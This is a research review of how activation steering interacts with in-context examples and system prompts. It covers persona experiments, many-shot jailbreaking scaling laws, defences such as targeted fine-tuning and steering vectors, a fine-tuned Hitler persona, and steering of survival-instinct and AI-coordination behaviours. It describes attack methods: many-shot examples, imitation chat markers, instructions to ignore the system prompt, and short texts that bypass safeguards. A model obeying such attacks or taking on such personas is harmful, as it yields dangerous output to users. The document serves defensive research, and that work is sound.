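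| Model or task | Probability of the behaviour | Crossover point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| High-prior trait (openness) | 0.87 | – |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |

The 70-billion-parameter model adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller ones often needed more. In the sentiment task, the examples showed financial news with the usual labels swapped, and the steering vector pointed from the standard labels to the swapped ones. This task has three possible answers instead of two and needed many more examples, but the formula still predicted the results well.

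The correlation is lowest for openness, a trait the model shows from the start. The researchers note that with such traits the belief can rise more sharply, or level off sooner, than the formula allows. Correlations also tend to be lower when the results cover a narrow range, and a trait that starts high has less room to rise. The five main personas start near zero and end near 100%, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

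### Where the formula breaks down

The formula holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the log-odds followed it at steering magnitudes between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Beyond these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards 50%, even with very long contexts. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a very large steering vector pushes the hidden state into a region where the linear classifier no longer applies.

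The persona's answer is Yes to exactly half the questions, so a model would average 50% whether it gave Yes and No equal probability on every question or answered Yes to all of them. An operator would want to know which of these failures had occurred.

Either way, the breakdown is an interaction that no change of scale can remove. Extreme steering moves the rate of persona answers towards 50%. This raises the rate with no examples, when the model rarely gives the persona's answer, and lowers it with 128 examples, when the model nearly always does. An operator who steers very hard against psychopathy may therefore get more psychopathic answers on short prompts than with no steering. Yet people still choose the steering strength by trial and error, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes.

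In Llama-3.1-8B, the narcissism persona tolerated larger steering magnitudes than the other personas, responded less to small ones, and needed more in-context examples to reach the crossover point. The researchers suspect that the narcissism questions carry a weaker signal of the persona, which would reduce the effect of both steering and examples.

Another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear response to steering. It may represent the relevant concepts nonlinearly, the method may have produced a poor vector, or the model may not represent the persona distinctly enough for any vector to capture. Researchers could check the vector's quality by computing it from different subsets of the data. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the vectors for datasets that were easier to steer stabilized with fewer samples. If the vectors for phi-4-mini-instruct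 never stabilized, a poorly constructed vector would be the more likely explanation.

Researchers normally compute steering vectors from single questions with no examples before them. Bigelow and colleagues also computed psychopathy vectors for Llama-3.1-8B from questions that followed up to 128 examples. When rescaled to the length of the ordinary vector, these vectors had a weaker effect, although the researchers had expected them to work better. The effect recovered slightly as the number of examples rose. Before rescaling, the vectors were much longer with one example in the context than with none, and they lengthened slowly as more were added. Their direction also changed, and their similarity to the ordinary vector dropped abruptly after a single example.

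The researchers don't explain this result. It fits poorly with the derivation, which gives each concept the same direction d in every context. If the difference between persona and non-persona answers has a different direction once examples are present, one might expect the ordinary vector to lose some of its effect there. But the ordinary vector worked better than the vectors from long contexts, so the direction that best separates the two answers in a context may not be the best one for steering.

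### Whether the fit shows that the effects add

A correlation of 0.98 on held-out data is impressive for a formula with four parameters, and it means that a smooth S-shaped curve describes most of the grid. Examples and steering could still interact, because a model in which examples gradually disable steering could produce almost the same numbers.

Suppose that the true log-odds in some model are

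m − 4 + √N − 0.1·m·√N

The last term makes each unit of steering worth one point with no examples, half a point with 25 and nothing with 100. Now describe the same model with an additive formula, 0.7m − 4 + √N, in which a unit of steering is always worth 0.7 points. The probabilities of the persona's answer, in per cent, are:

| Examples | m = −2, true | m = −2, additive | m = 0, both | m = +2, true | m = +2, additive |
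|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 40 | 35 |
| 16 | 23 | 20 | 50 | 77 | 80 |
| 36 | 77 | 65 | 88 | 94 | 97 |
| 64 | 97 | 93 | 98 | 99 | 99.6 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 99 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Across these 18 cells, the correlation between the true and the additive values is 0.996, because the number of examples causes most of the variation and the additive formula captures that effect correctly. In the bottom row, where steering has no effect left, the answers are so close to 100% that the formula's error is hard to see. The error is also hard to see in the crossover points, which are 25, 16 and 6 examples in the true model and 29, 16 and 7 under the additive formula.

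The held-out test is unlikely to catch this kind of error. Most of the steering magnitudes lie between −1 and 1, only 0.1 apart, so the formula was usually fitted to nearby magnitudes on both sides of the ones it had to predict. The fitting data also included every number of in-context examples. A harder test would fit the formula to contexts of up to 8 examples and then use it to predict how much steering changes the log-odds at 32 or 64. This would directly test whether a vector's effect on short prompts carries over to long ones.

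Another way to test additivity is to add a product term:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α) + δ·m·N^(1−α)

The effects are additive if δ is zero. In the invented model, δ is −0.1. Bigelow and colleagues don't report an estimate of δ or a comparison with this or any other rival formula. They could estimate δ from the data they already have, and the cells between about 10% and 90% would be the most informative. A δ close to zero with a narrow margin of error, for each persona and model, would be much stronger evidence that the effects are additive than the correlations are.

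Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages of a model's behaviour better than it fits the raw data, and they compare this to findings that crowds can judge well even when individuals don't. But averages can hide interactions between steering and context. Suppose steering adds one log-odds point to each of two questions on a short prompt, but after many examples it adds three points to one question and subtracts one from the other. The average effect is one point in both contexts, so the average shows no interaction, even though the effect changed on both questions and reversed on one. The researchers also averaged probabilities instead of log-odds, which can create an interaction that none of the individual questions has.

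Tan and colleagues' results give good reason to expect such differences between questions. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), they found that spurious biases explain much of how well steering works on individual inputs, and that for some concepts the vector produced the opposite of the intended effect. Bigelow and colleagues sampled 100 sequences per cell, so they could look at the spread between questions as well as the average.

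So far, the persona grid shows only that steering at moderate magnitudes predictably shifts the point at which in-context examples start to determine the model's behavior. It does not show whether a vector keeps its full effect past that point.

### Whether one direction is enough

If context can change how much effect a unit of steering has, the most likely reason is the geometry of the hidden states. The derivation assumes that belief changes along a straight line through them, so the same vector is right everywhere along that line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on a simpler task, giving Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After roughly 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number matched that distribution.

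The researchers then took hidden states from lists centred on 300 and tried to shift the predictions to 500. They used the same method as the persona experiment, adding half the difference between the average states for 300 and for 700. The centre of the predictions moved as intended, but their spread grew far too wide. The hidden states for centres between 300 and 700 lie on a curve, and the straight line between its ends passes through a region that contains none of these states. When the researchers moved the states along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to its proper value.

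A linear classifier that could tell 300 from 350 also worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve. If persona examples also move a model's hidden state along a curve, a fixed vector will line up with that curve better at some values of N than at others, so steering and the examples will interact. This result shows how additivity could fail, but not that it does fail in the persona grid, because yes-or-no questions about a persona may well be simpler than the centre and spread of a distribution.

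*Curveball Steering* (2026) reports related evidence on concepts closer to the personas. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the local steering directions for eight concepts, including power-seeking and rudeness, varied across regions of the activation space.

A single vector can also miss information that depends on the particular context. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) used contexts that followed the structure of one of two graphs, a grid or a ring. The researchers averaged over 1,000 contexts of each kind to get a grid-minus-ring vector, then added it to hidden states on 500 new pairs of prompts. Adding the vector moved the answers only part of the way from one graph to the other, while copying in hidden states from the other context moved them nearly all the way. The vector also worked better in one direction, although the term a·m gives +m and −m equal and opposite effects.

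The assumption of two opposed concepts does not fit ordinary text well. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B rate short stories for six emotions after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The spillover between two emotions had a correlation of 0.65 with how close they were in the model's ratings. A formula with only c and c′ can't represent this, because it puts anger and happiness into the same category, "not sad".

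Stories also have no natural equivalent of N, the number of in-context examples. One sentence can reverse the mood and the next ten can leave it unchanged, so the number of sentences is a poor measure of how much evidence a text contains. The persona experiment used much tidier contexts than models are given in actual use, since every example was a short exchange of the same form with a label that fitted the persona.

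In the story experiment, adding a vector from a linear classifier at a single layer had no effect on the ratings, which the researchers attributed to later layers correcting for the change. Adding vectors at seven consecutive layers did change the ratings. Vectors from differences of means, the kind used in the persona experiment, worked at a single layer. Whether the rest of the network cancels an intervention therefore depends partly on how researchers build the vector.

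### Extensions to other models and interventions

The half of the formula that deals with examples has some independent support. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reused the persona questions but measured belief inside the model. The paper computed an average hidden state for each of five personas, then expressed the hidden state at a new question as a weighted mix of those averages. The weight on the persona in the context rose with the number of examples, and its correlation with the log-odds of that persona's answer was 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

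The match is imperfect because the weight in Llama levelled off at around 0.7, while the formula takes belief to 100%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the format is partly responsible, since answering No to another persona's statement reveals little about which persona is speaking. They did not steer along these directions in a pretrained language model and leave that to future work, so their results don't show how steering and examples combine.

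Berczi, Kim and colleagues extended the idea to fine-tuning in 2026. They filled the context of Llama 3.3 70B with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as first-person questions and answers. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time, and the belief-dynamics formula closely fitted how this rate rose with the number of facts. The model's answers to unrelated questions also became less aligned with human values as it took on the persona. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at about 90%, whereas the formula continues towards 100%. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced essentially no new persona, even with 90 of them. Berczi and colleagues take this to mean that the facts must point to a coherent concept the model already has.

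The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts and added counter-examples to the context, showing an AI assistant answering as itself. The counter-examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two rounds of training, but only 14% after five. The researchers describe the later persona as having crystallised, but the results would look much the same if the effects of training and counter-examples simply added together in log-odds. The model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after two rounds and 99% after five, which are log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6. Counter-examples that lowered the log-odds by three would reduce the 71% to 11% but the 99% only to 83%, with no change in how the model responds to evidence.

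Two of their other results are harder to fit into the formula. With models from the first two rounds, four or eight counter-examples made the Hitler persona more likely, not less. The researchers think that the question-and-answer format triggered what the model had learned in training before the content took effect. In another version, they trained the persona to appear only when a prompt carried certain tags. Counter-examples with the tags lowered the rate of Hitler answers on tagged prompts from 60% to zero, but counter-examples without them raised it to 72%. A single belief that adds up all the evidence can't produce both effects, so the researchers propose that the model has a separate belief for each kind of prompt. They plan to fit fine-tuning and examples together on one grid, which would be the closest counterpart to the steering experiment.

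In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested steering on text generation rather than persona questions. They steered four Llama and Gemma models to write training texts in 11 languages, including Amharic and Slovak. The prompts contained either no examples or a few written by people. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the generated texts and scored it on real ones by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100.

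Cegin and colleagues report results for 24 combinations of model, layer and type of vector. On average, steering raised the F1 score by 2.7 points when the prompt had no examples and by 1.9 points when it had some. The gain was smaller for prompts with examples in 21 of the 24 combinations. They tuned the steering strength separately for each kind of prompt, so a strength that suited only prompts without examples can't explain the difference.

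On this scale, the effects of steering and examples overlap somewhat, but steering still helps when examples are present. The F1 score measures a second model trained on the output, however, so it reflects the log-odds of any answer only indirectly. F1 also has a maximum, so the gain from steering could shrink just because the examples had already raised the score.

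## Edits against long adversarial contexts

In the persona experiment, steering against a persona delayed the model's switch to that persona but didn't prevent the switch. A delay may not help much against many-shot jailbreaking, because the attacker chooses how many examples to include. To protect a model at every context length, an internal change has to weaken the effect of the examples themselves.

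### The starting point and the slope

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* gives a formula for how the unwanted answer becomes more likely as the attacker adds examples:

average of −log p(unwanted answer) = C·N^(−α) + K

The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. C determines how high the curve starts, the exponent α determines how fast it falls as N increases, and K is the floor it approaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, with an intercept of log C and a slope of −α.

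To lower the negative log-likelihood to L, the attacker needs [C/(L − K)]^(1/α) examples, so training that multiplies C by r multiplies the number of examples by r^(1/α). If training doubles C, the attacker needs four times as many examples when α is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many when α is 0.1. The latter may not fit in the model's context.

In this invented example, C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero before any defence. For simplicity, there is only one unwanted answer, so its probability is e^(−L).

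| Examples | No defence | C doubled | α halved | α reduced to 0 | K raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% | 0.03% | 3% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% | 0.03% | 4% |

Doubling C looks like the best of the four defences with one example but is the worst with 4,096. Halving the exponent delays the attack much longer, but the attack still succeeds with enough examples. Only setting the exponent to zero or raising the floor protects the model at every length.

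The floor, K, is harder to interpret when the answers are free text, because the researchers measured the probability of particular harmful texts. Even a model that always complied could word its answer in many ways, so K would be above zero for reasons unrelated to safety.

If training raises the intercept and leaves the exponent unchanged, it moves the line on the log-log plot by the same distance everywhere, so the effects of training and examples are additive on that plot but not in log-odds. In the table, doubling C lowers the log-odds of the unwanted answer by 8 with one example, by 1.3 with 64 and by 0.8 with 1,024. A defence that "only changed the intercept" therefore loses most of its effect in log-odds as the context grows, whereas the crossover formula assumes a constant shift.

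### Safety training that raised only the intercept

The attack never worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, around 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B give the harmful answers.

The researchers then measured the curve at several stages of ordinary safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning that rewards them. Training raised the intercept, making the harmful answer less likely when there were few examples, but it did not lower the exponent. They note that this might be enough for a model with a limited context. But they also found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another kind of attack can lower the intercept again. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents,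 so an attacker would need fewer extra examples to overcome the same rise in intercept.

Next they trained against the attack itself, fine-tuning a model to give harmless answers to attacks with up to ten examples and testing it with up to 30. The intercept rose again and the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar attacks, using a smaller Claude 2.0 model, had the same result. Neither kind of training changed the floor K significantly.

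After enough fine-tuning, harmless examples in the context no longer made harmless answers more likely, probably because the model already gave such answers without them. Although the model had learned the new behaviour thoroughly, harmful examples could still lead it to give harmful answers.

The plots show the model before and after targeted training, with few examples and with many, so this experiment covers all four factorial conditions. The published curves are averages of log-probability, so readers can see that the lines are roughly parallel but can't compute an interaction for each question.

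Some defences change only the context. Against an attack with 205 examples, putting sample refusals before the prompt lowered the success rate from 61% to 54%, while warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The researchers had not yet tested whether the warnings make the model less useful. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed safe example, on the theory that harmful examples shift a model much as fine-tuning would.

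Anthropic had already deployed some mitigations when it published the attack in 2024, so these curves may not describe later models well. Other attacks that use the context still work on recent models. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that this open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they added a short, fixed piece of text. This is not a many-shot attack, so the result does not show how the model's answers would change with the number of examples.

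### Whether fine-tuning removes a behaviour or makes it less likely at first

Safety training might only make a model less inclined to start behaving badly, without reducing its ability to do so. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this by suppressing a behaviour with fine-tuning and then trying to restore it with examples.

Their formula treats the model as working out which task the examples come from. With two candidate tasks, it amounts to

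log-odds of the task = log[ρ/(1−ρ)] + N·E·log(P⁺/P⁻)

Here ρ is the prior probability of the task. P⁺ is the probability of an example's answer if the model is doing that task, and P⁻ is the probability if it is doing the other one. E is a learning-efficiency term, which allows an example to count for more or less than one full update. (The paper calls it K, but it has nothing to do with the floor in the power law.)

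If each example adds 0.5 to the log-odds, a model with a 1% prior reaches even odds after about 9 examples. If training cuts the prior to 0.01%, it takes about 18, so a hundredfold reduction in the prior only doubles the length of the attack. To stop the attack at every length, training would have to reduce E to zero or make P⁺ equal to P⁻, so that examples carry no information about the task.

Arora and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on sequences from five random processes, each with its own statistical pattern. They then fine-tuned the models on one process and prompted them with examples from the other four. A little fine-tuning greatly lowered the fitted prior for these four, but hardly changed how well the models continued sequences from these processes once they had recognised the process. Examples could therefore bring the suppressed behaviour back. Enough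 fine-tuning also made the models worse at continuing the sequences, so examples restored less of the behaviour. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point.

They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Besides changing the prior, it lowered the fitted probabilities for all five processes, including the preferred one. The formula also fitted the curves less well as training went on, which makes its terms harder to interpret.

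As a realistic case, Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on tests that included harmful requests and three sets of personality questions. Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior for unsafe behaviours, but their fitted probability still approached 100% with enough examples. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning changed the prior and left the model's knowledge of the task intact. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computing power, compared with the original training, to do more than change the prior.

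The researchers tested the models before and after fine-tuning, with few and many examples, so both experiments include all four conditions. But the conclusion about knowledge depends on the formula. The researchers can read P⁺ from the data once the curve levels off, but they can only infer P⁻ from the curve's shape, and they acknowledge that such hidden terms are prone to overfitting.

Other formulas describe the curves about as well as the Bayesian one. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average normalised error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. The Bayesian formula extrapolated better from the first 5% of the synthetic curves, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

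Whether additivity holds depends on the formula. A lower prior shifts the log-odds of the task by the same amount at every length, while a higher intercept in the power law shifts the log-odds of the answer by less as the context grows. Both formulas fit real models about equally well, so these fits can't show whether safety training keeps its full effect in a long context.

### Targeted fine-tuning that flattened the curve

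Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with targeted training. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number sequences, included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

A chat model uses special markers to distinguish the user's text from the assistant's. An operator can remove these markers from a user's message, so an attacker has to use imitations. Half of the attacks in the training data had real markers and half had imitations.

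The researchers measured the slope of the log-log curve on four test sets. Two sets shared sources with the training data (one of harmful questions and one of prompts meant to make the model insult the user), and the other two did not. With imitation markers, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.022 to −0.013 on the familiar harmful questions and from −0.013 to +0.005 on the insult prompts. On the two unfamiliar sets, it changed the slope from −0.003 to +0.003 and from −0.007 to +0.001. The positive slopes mean that further examples made the unwanted text slightly less likely. With real markers, the fine-tuned model's slope was −0.011 on the familiar harmful questions and slightly positive on the other three sets.

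They also generated answers to 100 attacks per set and had GPT-4 judge them. These are the shares of inappropriate answers when the attacks had real markers:

| Test set | Untuned, 4 examples | Untuned, longest attack | Fine-tuned, 4 examples | Fine-tuned, longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, familiar | 7% | 46% | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, unfamiliar (1) | 7% | 29% | 0% | 1% |
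| Harmful questions, unfamiliar (2) | 3% | 22% | 8% | 4% |
| Insults | 42% | 97% | 2% | 3% |

The longest attack had 28 examples in the second unfamiliar set and 48 in the others. The published results cover the models with and without fine-tuning, each tested with 4 examples and with the longest attack. On insults, fine-tuning lowered the log-odds of an inappropriate answer by 3.6 with 4 examples and by 7.0 with 48. The effect was larger in the longer context, whereas raising the intercept alone would have made it smaller there. The exact sizes are uncertain because the low rates depend on only two or three answers out of 100. In the second unfamiliar set, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one with 4 examples, but this could easily be chance.

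Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 results to the imitation markers in their training data. Without the markers, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, so their flat curves fall within the training range. The 2024 researchers trained on attacks with at most 10 examples and tested with up to 30. A fair comparison would test the fine-tuned Llama on attacks several times longer than any in its training data, but those attacks would not fit in its 8,192-token context.

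The flattening was also incomplete. On the familiar harmful questions, where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. That is four times the model's limit, so the prompt would be too long for this model, but many newer models accept contexts of that length.

Fine-tuning did little measurable harm to performance on standard tests. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, the average fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within the margin of error. The model still learned a new task from harmless examples as well as before, and it refused fewer legitimate requests. In long, ordinary conversations, however, GPT-4 preferred the untuned model's answer in 53% of paired comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18%. The researchers think this reflects a change in style, since the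 judges found both models' answers acceptable when they rated them separately.

Removing the real markers provided much of the protection without any fine-tuning. When attacks used imitation markers, the untuned model answered nearly all the harmful questions appropriately, even in the longest attacks, but it still insulted users in more than half of cases. The researchers suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model struggles to recognise unfamiliar markers. If so, removing the real ones would protect larger models less.

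### Steering vectors as a defence

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering against the same attacks. They used vectors meant to help the model distinguish its own text from the user's, and varied the layer and strength. Each version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary learning from examples. Training the model to use such vectors didn't reliably beat fine-tuning alone.

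Wu and colleagues, who had improved how steering vectors are trained for AxBench, had more success with the narrower goal of stopping a model from following 20 simple rules, such as answering with emojis or writing only in capital letters. Their method, RePS, trains a single vector. Adding the vector should make the model prefer answers with a given feature, and removing its direction from the hidden state should make the model prefer answers without it. To suppress a feature, they then steered with a negative magnitude.

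They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to avoid the feature. The suppression score works like the overall AxBench score, except that the first rating rewards the absence of the feature. In the easier test, the user's query asked for the forbidden feature, and in the attack it also told the model to ignore the system prompt.

| Gemma model and steered layer | Vector, plain request | Vector, attack | Prompt before query, plain request | Prompt before query, attack |
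|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Steering was more robust than prompting only at the better layer of each of the two smaller models, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it was more robust in every model. Under attack, the steering vector scored below the prompt at layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layer 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, the attack also reduced the vector's score more than the prompt's at both layers.

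The evidence for steering is stronger in the larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the attack lowered the prompt's score by 0.50 points and the vector's by 0.23. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models are easier to attack this way because they are better at following instructions, including an instruction to ignore the system prompt. The defensive prompt was even weaker under attack when it came after the query, scoring 0.32, 0.17 and 0.14 in the 9-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models.

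The researchers chose the steering strength on the plain requests, so the vector might do better under attack with a different strength. It also worked much better for some rules than for others. It could stop the 12-billion-parameter model from using emojis or answering in a particular language, but was less successful at stopping it from using the past tense or the passive voice. Preventing harmful advice is a very different task from enforcing rules like these, so success with emojis may not carry over to it.

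A many-shot attack on Gemma-3-12B used up to 200 examples that broke the system prompt's rule. As the number of examples grew, the steering vector suppressed the feature much better than a prompt placed before the query. A prompt placed after the query did about as well as the vector, but the model tended to reveal that prompt's contents. Adding examples did not further reduce the relevance or fluency of the answers.

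In these long contexts, the steering covered only the answer and the 100 tokens before it. The unsteered model had therefore filled the attention cache for nearly all of the examples, and the vector had to counteract those examples at the end. This suggests that steering doesn't need to cover a whole long context to be useful. It's unclear whether covering more of the context would help, or whether the vector kept its full effect as examples accumulated.

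Answering that last question would require testing a model with no defence. Wu and colleagues report scores for the vector and for the prompts, but not for an undefended model under the same attacks, so two of the four factorial conditions are missing. If the vector's score stays level as examples accumulate, the vector's effect may have grown to match a stronger attack, or the examples after the first few may have strengthened the attack very little.

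### Steering only the prompt

Steering every token can make a model robust but worsen its answers. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a vector added only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The vector changes what the model stores in the attention cache for those tokens, and the model then writes its answer without further steering.

They reversed the roles of vector and prompt, so the vector adds a concept to the answer and the attack is a request that forbids that concept. The attacks average only 50 to 60 tokens, so they test conflicting instructions rather than long contexts. The scores are overall AxBench scores, and the accuracy figures come from a small set of school maths problems without an attack.

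| Method | Gemma-2-2B, score under attack | Gemma-2-2B, maths accuracy | Qwen2.5-32B, score under attack | Qwen2.5-32B, maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 79% | – | 97% |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.10 | 61% | 0.13 | 93% |
| Vector on every token | 0.74 | 6% | 0.93 | 7% |
| Same vector at half strength | 0.05 | 28% | 0.14 | 78% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.46 | 50% | 0.78 | 79% |

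Applying the vector to every token resisted the attack best but left the models almost unable to solve the problems. Halving the vector's strength restored much of the accuracy in Qwen but removed nearly all of the robustness. Applying the vector only to the prompt gave Qwen about the same accuracy as the half-strength vector and a score under attack more than five times as high, but accuracy was still 18 percentage points lower than without steering. Some of that loss comes from the scoring. A model steered towards programming sometimes wrote code that would compute the right answer, which the researchers counted as wrong unless the number itself appeared.

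Without an attack, the prompt-only vector had the highest score in Qwen, at 1.10, compared with 0.98 for the vector on every token and 1.06 for the prompt. The attack therefore lowered the score by about 0.33 points for the prompt-only vector and about 0.06 for the vector on every token. One plausible reason is that the vector on every token is still being added while the model writes, whereas the prompt-only vector can affect the output only through a few cached entries that compete with the rest of the prompt.

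If so, longer prompts should weaken the prompt-only vector, and its scores were lower on longer prompts in the smaller models. On maths prompts of about 1,000 tokens, each containing five worked examples, the prompt-only vector scored 0.39 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.80 on short instructions. In Qwen it scored 1.08, almost as high as on short instructions. The longer prompts were also about a different subject, so length may not be the only cause of the drop in Gemma. Nobody has tested this kind of vector against hundreds of adversarial examples.

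Bao and colleagues don't report how an unsteered model scores on the concepts, with or without the attack, so this experiment also lacks two of the four conditions. This matters less than in the suppression tests, because an unsteered model would rarely mention an unrelated concept and would probably score close to zero in both cases. If so, the vector applied to every token keeps nearly all of its effect under attack, as measured on the AxBench scale. We can't tell whether this also holds in log-odds when the unsteered scores are so close to zero.

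## Steering combined with system prompts and instructions

Most of the experiments on attacks lack one or two of the four conditions needed to measure an interaction. For system prompts, Panickssery and colleagues ran all four in 2023, when they tested every combination of three steering multipliers (−1, 0 and +1) and three system prompts (none, one asking for a behaviour and one asking for its opposite). For each of seven behaviours, they gave 50 multiple-choice questions to Llama 2 13B Chat and recorded the average probability of the answer that showed the behaviour.

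### When steering and the prompt push the same way

The table shows the results of steering towards the behaviour (m = +1), with and without the system prompt that asked for it. The last column gives the interaction, calculated after converting the averages to log-odds.

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.0 |
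| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.0 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.0 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 | +0.6 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | +0.7 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 | −1.1 |

For AI coordination, corrigibility (the model accepting changes to itself) and survival instinct, the effects of steering and the system prompt add almost exactly. Bigelow and colleagues would predict this if a system prompt shifts the model's belief the way their examples did. The zero for sycophancy means little, because the steering vector slightly lowered the behaviour it should have raised.

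Steering improved the refusal results when used without the prompt but worsened them when combined with it. Rescaling the scores cannot remove this reversal, but the evidence for it is a drop of only three percentage points, from 95%, over 50 questions. The positive interactions for myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward sooner) and hallucination are also uncertain, because the published figures are averages and the questions within a set may differ a lot.

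In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran a larger test on free text with IFEval, a benchmark that uses a script to check whether an answer obeys a formatting instruction, such as a required number of sections. The model received the instruction in the prompt, through steering, in both ways or not at all. One steering method added the same vector at every token of the answer, while the other varied the strength from token to token. Both acted at a single layer, and the researchers kept the overall strength the same with and without the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction.

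| Model and steering method | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, constant | 11.9 | 11.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, constant | 10.6 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 74.2 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-7B, constant | 6.8 | 19.0 | 61.8 | 77.6 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, constant | 11.4 | 13.4 | 85.7 | 91.5 | +0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, token-specific | 11.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 | −1.3 |
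| Gemma-2-2B, token-specific | 10.6 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 83.2 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B, token-specific | 6.8 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 85.5 | −1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, token-specific | 11.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 93.1 | −1.9 |

The constant vector did almost nothing by itself in three of the four models, but it raised compliance by 6 to 7 percentage points when the prompt also gave the instruction. Testing steering alone would have made it look ineffective. The token-specific method worked well alone, but adding the instruction to the prompt cut its effect by more than half, measured in log-odds.

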